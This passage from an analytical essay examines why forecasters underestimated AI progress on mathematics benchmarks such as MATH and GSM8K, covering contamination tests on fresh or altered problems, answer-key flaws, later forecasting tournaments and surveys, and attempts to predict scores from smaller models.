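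A score near zero is hard to interpret, even for a forecaster with no psychological bias. In the five-step formula, improving each step's reliability from 30% to 55% raises the final score from 0.2% to 5%. Another 25 points, to 80%, raises it to 33%. A forecaster who sees only final scores can't tell whether a model that scores 5% will stay near that level or is about to improve very quickly.

Forecasters might have done better with a base rate for how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks in the year after their release. One reader suggested this after the contest's first results came in, citing LAMBADA, a test of predicting a missing word from a long passage, where the record reportedly rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. The rise on MATH was almost the same, but the reader already knew the MATH result when choosing the example, and acknowledged arguing in hindsight. A real base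 rate would have to cover every benchmark that began below, say, 10%, including those on which nobody made progress. If the typical first-year gain were about five points, the crowd's median would look reasonable and LAMBADA would look like an exception.

Forecasters had some of this information. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that enormous models had already nearly solved most other text benchmarks, including an earlier collection of computer-generated mathematics problems. They argued that MATH was different because scores rose slowly with model size. That argument was fairly good at the time and may have given forecasters who knew the base rate a reason to set it aside.

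The last explanation is that the important results were not yet public. The GSM8K and scratchpad papers came out after the contest closed, which supports this explanation. One test would be whether later forecasts, such as the first predictions on Barnett's Metaculus question, were much higher, but there is no known record of those forecasts.

Some evidence suggests that timing isn't the whole explanation. Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting were both public when Barnett and Besiroglu offered their bet in April 2022, yet Minerva's result still caused a significant update in that discussion. Knowing about the new methods evidently didn't make a score of 50% seem inevitable. This is suggestive at best, because the bet was about AI over several years rather than MATH in June 2022.

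### In the forecasters' defence

The papers of 2021 contain early signs of what worked, which are easy to find in hindsight, alongside many other ideas that looked promising but had nothing to do with the June 2022 record. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss systems that write formal proofs for a computer to check. Cobbe and colleagues devoted most of their paper to verifiers, but Minerva did not use one. A forecaster who bet on verifiers in October 2021 would have had good evidence but been wrong about how the record would be broken.

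To check fairly whether the result was foreseeable, someone would have to list, without knowing the outcome, every method that looked promising in 2021, and then count how many led to a large gain within a year. Nobody seems to have done this for mathematics.

Knowing that a method exists also doesn't tell a forecaster how much it will help or when anyone will use it. For the MATH record to pass 50% by 30 June 2022, the methods had to work on competition problems, a company with a very large model had to apply them, and it had to publish before the deadline. Suppose a well-informed forecaster thought each of these had an even chance, given the ones before it. The probability of all three would be

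$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 12.5\%.$$

That forecast is invented and quite optimistic for 2021. Like any forecast that combines a likely small gain with an unlikely large one, it could have had a median close to the crowd's 12.7% and still included 50.3% in its 90% interval.

This defence works better for the medians than for the narrow intervals. By August 2021 forecasters could see that very few people had worked on MATH and that the paper had tested written solutions on only one small model. They also knew that models had quickly reached high scores on other text benchmarks. Even without guessing that Google would train a model on mathematical papers, they could have seen that a very high score was possible. The contest's entry form made it harder to express this uncertainty, but by Lifland's own account his forecast would probably have missed even with a better form.

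## Tests on fresh problems: how much of the gain was real

The forecasters may have missed because the benchmark scores overstated the models' ability. Both benchmarks were public, so a model's training text could have contained the test problems, which researchers call contamination. A more lenient grader or mistakes in the answer key could also distort a score. Researchers have tested for contamination by giving models new or altered problems and measuring how far their scores drop. Most drops are small, and for the strongest models they are close to zero on problems of the same difficulty.

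The later tests don't include PaLM or Minerva, so the most direct evidence about the 2022 record comes from the Google team that set it.

### Google's checks on Minerva

The scientific papers in Minerva's extra training data go up to February 2021, the month before MATH came out. The web pages date from January 2022, so they were the more likely source of any leaked MATH problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues ran three checks for memorised problems, all on the 62-billion-parameter model.

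They first took the 100 correctly answered problems on which the model's sampled answers agreed most, because a memorised answer should keep coming up. They searched the web pages for text with similar wording and read the 250 closest matches. Many came from homework-help sites, but none of the 250 contained any of the 100 problems. The search did not cover PaLM's original training text, which could also have contained some of the problems.

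Next they picked 20 problems that the model had solved and changed the wording or the numbers. The model showed no clear advantage on the original versions, even though choosing problems it had already solved favored those versions. Twenty problems are too few to reveal a small effect, but a drop of half or more would have been hard to miss.

Finally, they compared the model's solutions with the official ones. On 160 of the 5,000 test problems, at least one of its 256 attempts closely matched the official wording. Most of these solutions were short, so there were few ways to write them. Removing the attempts most like the official solutions hardly changed the result of the vote. If the model had solved all 160 problems only because it had memorised the answers, counting them as wrong would lower its score from 43.4% to 40.2%.

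The 540-billion-parameter model, which set the record of 50.3%, may have memorised more than the smaller model. Even if its whole advantage came from memorisation, the record without it would still have been about 43%.

The team also read the reasoning behind a sample of the smaller model's answers and estimated that 8% of its correct final answers came from wrong or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% on the hardest problems. The score therefore slightly overstates how many problems the model really solved. This issue is separate from contamination, and graders had ignored the reasoning in 2021 too.

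### New and rewritten grade-school problems

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested models on GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K. The data company Scale AI paid people about $180,000 to write and check the problems without help from a language model. The team kept the problems private so that developers could not train on them.

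The team matched the new problems to GSM8K by number of steps and size of answers, so that a lower score wouldn't just mean the new problems were harder. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and a new one, they identified the new one 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 GSM8K problems, so the new set may be slightly easier.

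| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B Chat | 43.7% | 35.7% | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.2% | 54.4% | −0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | −0.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1% | 92.3% | +1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | +2.2 |

The 8-point drop was the largest of any model. GPT-4 did slightly better on the new problems than on GSM8K, although OpenAI had trained it on problems from the GSM8K training set. The small model Phi-1.5, tested without the finetuning that Liu and colleagues used to get it past 80% on GSM8K, dropped by about 5 points.

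Score changes for individual models are noisy. With a different prompt, Llama 3 8B Instruct lost 2.3 points instead of 6.2, and a DeepSeek mathematics model lost 6 points instead of gaining 3. Patterns across model families are more reliable. Nearly every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems.

Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems tended to have larger drops in score on the fresh problems, which suggests that some had seen the test problems before. But the correlation was only 0.36, and Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops even though it did not assign the text an especially high probability. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on very similar problems, or released whichever version of a model scored best on GSM8K. Either practice could raise a score even if the test set had not leaked.

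Another approach is to rewrite existing problems. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K test problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Changing the names had little effect, but changing the numbers lowered most models' scores. Phi-2 fell from 53.0% to 41.4%, and OpenAI's o1-preview from 96.0% to 92.7%, while GPT-4o stayed at 95%.

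The largest drop in the paper's results, 24.4 points for Google's Gemma 7B, is probably a mistake. The paper lists the same score on the rewritten problems for two versions of that model, even though their scores on the originals differ by 17 points.

The smaller drops may also be due to chance. A score of 53% on 100 problems has a standard error of 5 points, but Mirzadeh and colleagues' main statistical test treated the original scores as exact. They acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under an alternative test that allows for this error. The rewritten problems also have slightly larger numbers. For these reasons, GSM1k is better evidence about contamination.

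Scores dropped much further when the team added an irrelevant clause. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. GPT-4o scored 63.1% on such problems and o1-preview 77.4%. A small Microsoft model, Phi-3 mini, fell from 85% to 18%.

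This is a real weakness, but it is weak evidence of whether the original scores came from memory, because the extra clause makes the problem harder. Some of the clauses are also confusing. One question asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful person might also be unsure whether to ignore it.

*Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025), a paper on altered mathematics benchmarks, describes many studies as showing that language models lack true mathematical understanding and only match complex patterns. That may be right, but a model that solves new problems almost as often as old ones has still improved at what the benchmark measures.

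### Altered competition problems

For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 12 doctoral students altered 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. For each problem, they wrote one version that could be solved by the original method and another that looked similar but needed a different and usually harder method.

| Model | Original | Altered, same method | Altered, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
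| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The same-method column is the better test of memorised answers. MetaMath lost almost two thirds of its score, but all of that loss came from problems in MATH's training set, which developers are allowed to use. When the problems were altered, its score fell from 32.3% to 7.3% on those from the training set and rose from 5.2% to 7.8% on those from the test set. Across the 18 models, the largest same-method drop on test-set problems was 7 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Only 115 of the problems came from the test set, so chance could explain part of that drop.

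Every model scored lower on the versions that required a new method, partly because those problems are harder. But some models also applied the old method where it no longer worked. In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the probability that three chosen people sit next to each other, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three are chosen in order and the second must sit beside both the first and the third, which lowers the answer to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes still answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% to this kind of memorisation.

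The newest models in these tests date from around the start of 2025, when the best models already scored above 90% on MATH. For these newest models, comparisons that used the same method show little sign that leaked answers explain scores that high.

### Flawed problems and the 500-problem test

Mistakes in the answer key usually lower a model's score. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such mistakes in a random sample of 300 GSM8K test problems. They gave the problems to several leading models and checked by hand every problem that at least one model got wrong. This work was the forerunner of GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of the test set.

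They removed 26 problems as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. Those 27 problems make up 9% of the sample, although they report 5% for GSM8K in their text. In one flawed problem, a farmer has ten stalls and then divides some new cows among "the twenty stalls". OpenAI originally estimated that 1.7% of problems had serious errors.

Leading models score about 95% on GSM8K, so if 9% of the problems are flawed, the models must match the official answer on some of the flawed ones. They may have memorised those answers or read an unclear question the way its writer did. Vendrow and colleagues also found that some of the remaining errors were real mistakes by the models, so a model that scores 95% has not necessarily mastered grade-school mathematics.

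For MATH, confusion more often arises because people quote scores from two different tests under the same name. Minerva scored 50.3% on the full test set of 5,000 problems. MATH-500 is the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues held back in 2023 after using the other 4,500 for training. The team chose the 500 at random, so they cover the whole range of difficulty, although some forum posts describe them as the hardest problems.

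The two tests should give similar scores on average, but scores on the smaller one, MATH-500, are less precise. The June 2023 record of 69.6% on MATH-500 has a margin of error of about 4 points either way, compared with 1.4 points for Minerva's score. The larger margin hardly affects a comparison with the forecast of 21%, but it matters when two models are a point or two apart.

### Whether the forecasts would still have missed

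The forecasters were predicting the best score on MATH itself, so their 12.7% forecast was wrong whatever caused the gain. To see whether they also underestimated the models' ability, one can subtract from the actual score a generous allowance for each factor that may have inflated it.

The more flexible grader added at most 1.2 points in Lewkowycz and colleagues' comparisons. A harsh correction for contamination is to apply the relative drop of 27% that one Mistral model showed on *GSM-Symbolic*, where its score fell from 42.0% to 30.5%. The last row of the table also excludes the 8% of correct answers that had faulty reasoning, although the forecasters had no reason to exclude such answers.

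| Adjustment to Minerva's MATH score | Score left |
|---|---|
| None | 50.3% |
| Stricter grader | 49.1% |
| 27% of the remainder lost to contamination | 35.7% |
| 8% of correct answers removed for faulty reasoning | 32.8% |

The forecast would still have been 20 points too low. The crowd's median forecast for June 2024 was 31%, so even this reduced score came two years earlier than the crowd expected. Applying MetaMath's much larger drop instead of the Mistral model's would leave about 16%, still above the forecast for 2022.

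One published result could reverse this conclusion. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier test, Functional-MATH, in which changing the numbers in MATH problems reportedly cut scores by 58% to 80% in relative terms. A drop that large would reduce the 50.3% score to between 10% and 21%, a range that includes the forecast of 12.7%.

A drop that large is not credible for Minerva. The model would have to lose about three quarters of its correct answers to fall to the forecast, and Google's test with altered problems showed no clear drop. Functional-MATH tested other models, the best of which was GPT-4, and Huang and colleagues found no such gap in the newer models they tested. Still, Google's test used only 20 problems and a smaller model, so an independent test of the record-setting Minerva would have been much better evidence.

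The GSM8K gain is less certain, because Google did not report the same checks for that benchmark. Subtracting 8 points, the largest drop found on GSM1k, from Minerva's 78.5% leaves 70.5%, well above the 55% that OpenAI reached in 2021. The harsher 27% relative cut would leave 57% and erase almost all of the gain. But PaLM's score rose from 17.9% to 56.9% when only the prompt changed. Memorised final answers probably don't explain that rise, because they should have helped with both prompts. PaLM could have memorised whole solutions that only the second prompt brought out, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

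## Forecasts people have made since the 2022 surprise

The forecasts for June 2022 were far too low, even after generous allowances for inflated scores. Forecasters seemed to learn quickly from this on MATH, where forecasts made within weeks of Minerva missed by about 5 points instead of 38. But superforecasters kept underestimating AI in mathematics. The best-known later success was a forecast for 2025 that was right to within a point, though some of the forecasters had already seen more than half of the gain.

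### The forecasts for June 2023

On 17 July 2022, seventeen days after Google announced Minerva, Steinhardt registered his own forecast of the best MATH score as of 30 June 2023. He reports in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) that the actual score, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had been very slightly too optimistic. On MMLU, the result of 86.4% fell at his 66th percentile.

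Steinhardt and his research group spent about an hour on the forecast. The MATH record had risen by 43.4 points in fifteen months, or 2.9 points a month, and at that pace it would reach about 85% by June 2023. But the group saw that on other benchmarks, scores had often risen quickly at first and then more slowly. At 60% of the earlier pace, the record would reach 71%. They also listed ways to improve on Minerva and guessed how much each might add. Steinhardt then moved his forecast slightly towards the Metaculus median of 74%.

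A year later he went back to the list and estimated what had produced the new record:

| Source of improvement | Points expected in July 2022 | Points in Steinhardt's later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A better way than voting to choose an answer | 8, up to 25 | about 10, but the result did not count |
| Further training on more mathematics | 5 | −1 |
| Better chains of thought | 3 to 5, up to 10 | 8 |
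| A better balance between model size and training text | 4, but unlikely to happen | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More general training text | not on the list | 2 |

The last column is guesswork because OpenAI did not publish the size or training data of GPT-4, the model behind the record. The gains that counted add up to 18 points, but the record rose by 19.3.

Steinhardt had forgotten that developers usually train a larger model on more text as well. He had also assumed that the next record-holder would match Minerva in every respect, but OpenAI used far less mathematical text in its further training. His estimate of the gain from chains of thought was about right, but he had expected it to come mainly from better prompts, and he now credits most of it to training the model on its own correct solutions. He called his reasoning "good but not great", which seems fair.

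Metaculus opened its question on 4 July 2022, four days after the Minerva announcement, so everyone who answered it could have known the new record. The mid-July median of 74% was 4.4 points too high. The last forecast Metaculus shows for that date is a little worse, with a median of 76.3% and half the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%.

Hypermind's median for MATH stood at 64.1% in mid-July, 5.5 points too low. The other crowd's forecast was too high by about the same amount. Steinhardt nevertheless ranked Hypermind last, because its MMLU median of 72.5% was far below the result. He had objected to that number at the time, because combining the strengths of two existing models would already have given about 74%. Hypermind's forecasters had until 14 August to revise their forecasts. One participant later asked whether the pool still contained forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated,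 which would explain part of the error.

A later review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), concludes from this record that machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. The evidence that researchers improved is thin. Researchers registered no forecasts in 2021 to compare with, and the later forecasts come from Steinhardt and from experts whose forecasts for 2024 he judged before that year began.

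The second year was also easier to predict. The odds of a right answer on MATH had risen fourteenfold by June 2022, but they grew only by a factor of 2.3 over the next twelve months. A forecaster who took only the new record from Minerva, and still expected the odds to double each year as the 2021 crowd had, would have predicted 67%. The good forecasts for 2023 are therefore weak evidence that anyone had become better at predicting jumps.

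### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts in AI and other fields. They made forecasts about threats to humanity and about shorter-term questions, then tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. Two of the questions were about the best MATH score in 2024 and in 2030.

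The superforecasters' first answers were very low, with a 95th percentile of only 55% for 2024. Minerva's 50.3% became public at about the time these answers were due. Steinhardt attributes the low answers to the superforecasters' failure to predict Minerva, and adds that some of them may have run out of time. The experts' first answers were much higher, but perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva before answering.

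The superforecasters raised their forecasts in the second stage, around October. One participant cited the result of the 2021 contest as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". The experts ended with a median of 80% for 2024 and a 95th percentile of 95%. Steinhardt's median for that year was almost identical, at 80.7%, but his 95th percentile was higher, at 97.5%.

The institute scored the first batch of questions in September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, presumably meaning a result at least that good:

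| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The MATH figures almost certainly refer to the 2024 question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers questions that resolved by mid-2025, and the only other MATH question was for 2030.

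The probabilities also give a rough idea of the score the institute used. On a bell curve with the experts' median and 95th percentile, a 21.4% chance corresponds to a score of about 87% or more. Barnett's question resolved at 94.8% in January 2025, well above that, so the institute may have used a date earlier in 2024. This is only a guess, since the institute may have averaged individual forecasts instead of using the group's curve.

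The experts did not do badly on the three benchmarks, since a result given a 20% or 25% chance is only a mild surprise. The superforecasters' record is harder to excuse, particularly on MATH, where they gave the outcome less than a 10% chance even after revising their forecasts in light of Minerva. Both groups were far off on the Olympiad.

The AI experts may have been more accurate because they were more optimistic, rather than because they knew more about AI. In the same tournament, the climate experts also expected faster progress in their own field than the superforecasters did, and this made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and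 the experts 0.60 million. Across all 38 resolved questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate.

A simple rule that extended the current trend did better than the typical individual on those 38 questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, this was partly because many quantities changed slowly and many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. The rule would not have worked for MATH, where a straight line through the 2021 and 2022 records passes 100% before the end of 2023.

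### The AI Digest survey for 2025

In a survey by the AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress to the public, 421 people forecast what would happen by the end of 2025. They were a very different group from the superforecasters. Most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and 73% said they had some experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

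Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results on five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
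| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The scale on RE-Bench puts the starting code at 0 and human experts at 1, so a score can exceed 1.

These forecasts and the ranges around them were much better than those of 2021. Respondents could add an 80% credible interval, and across all five benchmarks 81% of these intervals contained the result, almost exactly the 80% expected. The share was 76.5% on FrontierMath and 70% on Cybench. However, only about a third of the respondents gave valid intervals, and they may have been the more careful ones.

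Whether respondents showed foresight on FrontierMath depends on how many had seen o3's score. OpenAI announced the model in December 2024, while the survey was open, and reported a score of about 24%, twelve times the previous record. To be right, respondents who answered after the announcement had to predict a rise of about 17 points, while those who answered before it had to predict a rise of nearly 39.

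Epoch AI writes that the median forecast before the o3 announcement was "around 30%" below the result, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. If these are relative differences, the early median was about 28% and the later one about 45%. If they are percentage points, the medians were about 11% and 51%. It is unclear how many people were in each group, but the overall median of 40% is closer to the later group's on either reading, which suggests that most people answered after the announcement.

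The distinction affects how to judge the early respondents. With the record at 2%, a forecast of 28% would have been bold and fairly good, while 11% would have been a miss much like the one on MATH. In either case, the published median of 40% combines two errors in opposite directions, so its accuracy was partly luck.

The o3 announcement also led some well-informed people to expect too much. In May 2025, an Epoch AI analyst predicted that FrontierMath scores would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half are at graduate level, so a model that could solve most graduate problems should have scored about 75%. But the levels did not reliably predict which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

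OpenAI measured o3's 24% itself, while the later result came from Epoch AI's tests. On Epoch's tests, o3's best score was closer to 18.7%, so the rise during 2025 was larger than it looks.

The forecasts for Cybench were the furthest off. Few respondents explained their forecasts, but some wrote that the tasks looked hard, and many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that is good at breaking into computers invites scrutiny. The latter were wrong about what companies would publish, which is a separate question from what models can do.

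People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 gave higher forecasts on FrontierMath than people who expected this later, but their forecasts across the five benchmarks were slightly less accurate. The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

### Forecasts and results in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs a regular panel of experts. For 2026, the panel forecast a best score of 14% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, scored 33% on an earlier set of the hardest problems. The new problems may be harder, so the comparison isn't exact, but the forecast looks much too low.

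The largest recent jump in mathematics was on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected many of the problems and cut the total from 50 to 43. Errors in the original set may have lowered the early scores, but they probably explain little of the rise of more than 90 points.

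A rise this fast counts against forecasters only if they recorded a lower forecast beforehand. Without such a forecast, a rough comparison is to suppose that in July 2025 someone expected the odds of a right answer to triple each year, as the AI Digest respondents did for Cybench. That person would have predicted about 16% for September 2026.

### Evidence against a general bias towards slowness

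Despite these examples, people don't seem to underestimate AI progress consistently. Javier Prieto of Open Philanthropy examined 69 resolved questions about AI in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). For each one, he calculated how much probability the Metaculus crowd had placed below the actual result. If a crowd has no bias, these numbers should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and taken together they did.

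When Prieto separated the questions by subject, however, he found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. The lack of overall bias therefore depends on the mix of questions and doesn't contradict the forecasting record on MATH. Prieto also doubted that some of the other questions had much to do with AI progress. Several concerned a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for simulations.

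Most of those questions resolved before GPT-4's release or soon after, so they are little help in judging whether forecasters later corrected themselves. They do show that forecasts can be far too high. When the crowd overestimated a result, the true value was more likely to fall below the crowd's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th.

Surveys of researchers also show errors that vary by subject. On their blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper describe two surveys in which the research group AI Impacts asked experts when AI would reach various milestones. The experts' 2016 forecasts were reasonably accurate overall, but they overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language.

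The experts were less accurate in the second survey, in mid-2022. They expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, or answer simple factual questions better than an expert with a search engine, but models did both within months. Cotra and Piper concluded that researchers had become better at forecasting benchmarks but still underestimated what models could do outside them.

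The AI Digest respondents also guessed too low on one question and too high on another. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Their forecast for SWE-bench Verified is the clearest recent case of people expecting too much from AI on a benchmark, but the benchmark may be partly to blame. Epoch AI doubted that it was, citing estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. If no correct solution could pass those tests, a perfect programmer would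 score about 84%, and the median forecast of 88% was impossible to reach honestly.

### Before and after a new method

With both MATH and FrontierMath, people knew of the methods and were still surprised by what they could do. Chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting were public several months before Minerva, and OpenAI released o1 three months before it announced o3. Forecasts might still do well once a new method is public and poorly just before, but these two cases fit that pattern only if Minerva and o3 themselves count as the new methods.

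Forecasters seem to do better when they have seen the new method's score on the same benchmark. The AI Digest survey allows a small test of this. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified had published o3 scores, and the median forecast was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. The survey listed no o3 score for OSWorld or Cybench, and the median forecasts for these were 13 and 20 points too low, respectively.

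RE-Bench doesn't fit the pattern, since its best score came from an older model and the forecast was still close. But that score may be an underestimate, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and a stronger model might have scored higher. Five benchmarks are also too few to support a firm conclusion.

Comparing the predicted and actual growth in the odds suggests why a published score helps so much:

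| Forecast | Predicted growth in the odds | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2025, starting from o3 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| FrontierMath, 2025, starting from o3 | 2.1 times | 2.2 times |
| MATH, to June 2023 (Metaculus) | 2.8 times | 2.3 times |
| MMLU, to June 2023 (Hypermind) | 1.3 times | 3.1 times |
| OSWorld, 2025 | 4.6 times | 8.2 times |
| Cybench, 2025 | 3.0 times | 8.5 times |
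| MATH, to June 2022 (Hypermind) | 2.0 times | 14 times |

Predicted growth in the odds ranges from 1.3 to 4.6 times, and actual growth from 1.7 to 14 times. Forecasters mostly expected the odds to grow two- to fivefold in about a year, and they did well when that happened. Once a new method has a published score, the starting point for a forecast already includes the jump it produced, and the growth that remains is more often ordinary. If this explanation is right, forecasters in 2023 and 2025 could have looked better than those of 2021 without being more skilled.

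Sensible forecasts should vary less than results, because nobody knows in advance which benchmark will jump. Forecasters can only allow for a jump by giving a wide range. The AI Digest respondents who gave intervals mostly made them wide enough. This is the best sign in these cases that people had learned something from 2022.

Differences in time span complicate the comparison. The tournament's participants forecast two or three years ahead and the survey's respondents only one, so the tournament left more time for a second jump. Prieto found no link between accuracy and time span in the Metaculus questions, but he compared periods of under a year with periods of about two years.

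Private information also matters. One person who took part in both Hypermind's 2022 contest and the tournament declined to answer the MMLU questions because they had learned GPT-4's score many months before the public did, while everyone else was still forecasting from the old record.

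## Predicting reasoning scores from smaller or earlier models

Since 2023, researchers have replaced the straight-line extrapolation used in 2021 with formulas that predict a large model's results from those of smaller models, in one case across a thousandfold difference in training computation. These formulas work best when developers train and prompt the large model in the same way as the small ones. Google trained and prompted Minerva differently from earlier models, and none of these methods would have predicted its score from the 2021 data. Human forecasters had a similar limit, as they predicted MATH scores much better once a new method had a published score.

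### Why exact answers are hard to predict

In the five-step formula used earlier, a model that gets each step right with probability $p$ solves the problem with probability $p^5$.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 95% | 77% |

On a problem that takes five steps, all of which must be right, raising accuracy per step from 60% to 70% adds 9 points to the score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 26. A model whose accuracy per step improves at a steady rate will therefore show faster and faster gains in its score, and a straight line fitted to its early scores will underestimate later ones.

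Logarithms remove much of this distortion, because

$$-\log(p^5) = 5 \times (-\log p).$$

If $-\log p$ shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in computation, then so does $-\log$ of the score. A forecaster can fit a simple curve to the logarithm of the score and then convert back. But the logarithm of zero is undefined, so a forecaster can't extrapolate this way from a model that never solves a problem.

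### The dispute over sudden gains

In 2022 Jason Wei, who also led the chain-of-thought paper, and other researchers reported that on some tasks models do no better than chance up to a certain size and then improve quickly. They called these emergent abilities. If such gains have no earlier signs, small models can't help predict them.

Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the choice of metric. Exact-match grading gives no credit for a nearly right answer. A smoother measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer, should show steady progress.

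The five-step example shows how this can happen. But people who use a model usually need the right answer, so a forecaster still has to predict the exact score. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They still found a sudden rise on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, even with a smooth, probability-based measure.

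Some jumps may also have appeared because studies tested too few models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that a steep but smooth curve looks like a jump when a study tests only five models spread over many orders of magnitude. They tested dozens of models on four tasks from Wei's list, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, and the scores followed S-shaped curves.

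Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on the probability that models give to wrong options, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 20% and the most likely wrong option 10%, while a larger model gives them 30% and 35%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though it gives the right option a higher probability than the smaller model does. This problem doesn't affect GSM8K or MATH, where a model writes its own answer.

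A smoother metric can therefore show progress before the score rises, at least on some tasks, but it doesn't show when the score will rise.

### Predicting GPT-4's coding results

The best-known successful prediction concerns computer code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, OpenAI predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computation. For each problem, the team estimated the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. They then fitted

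$$-\text{mean}\left[\log(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k},$$

where $C$ is the computation used in training, and $\alpha$ and $k$ are constants.

OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 had finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. On the third-easiest group, the only one it shows, GPT-4's result was almost exactly on the predicted curve. OpenAI reports that the other predictions were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. It doesn't say how large the errors were.

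The 15 missing problems matter because a sudden gain would be most likely to appear among problems that small models hardly ever solve. The formula can't include them because it only works for problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts.

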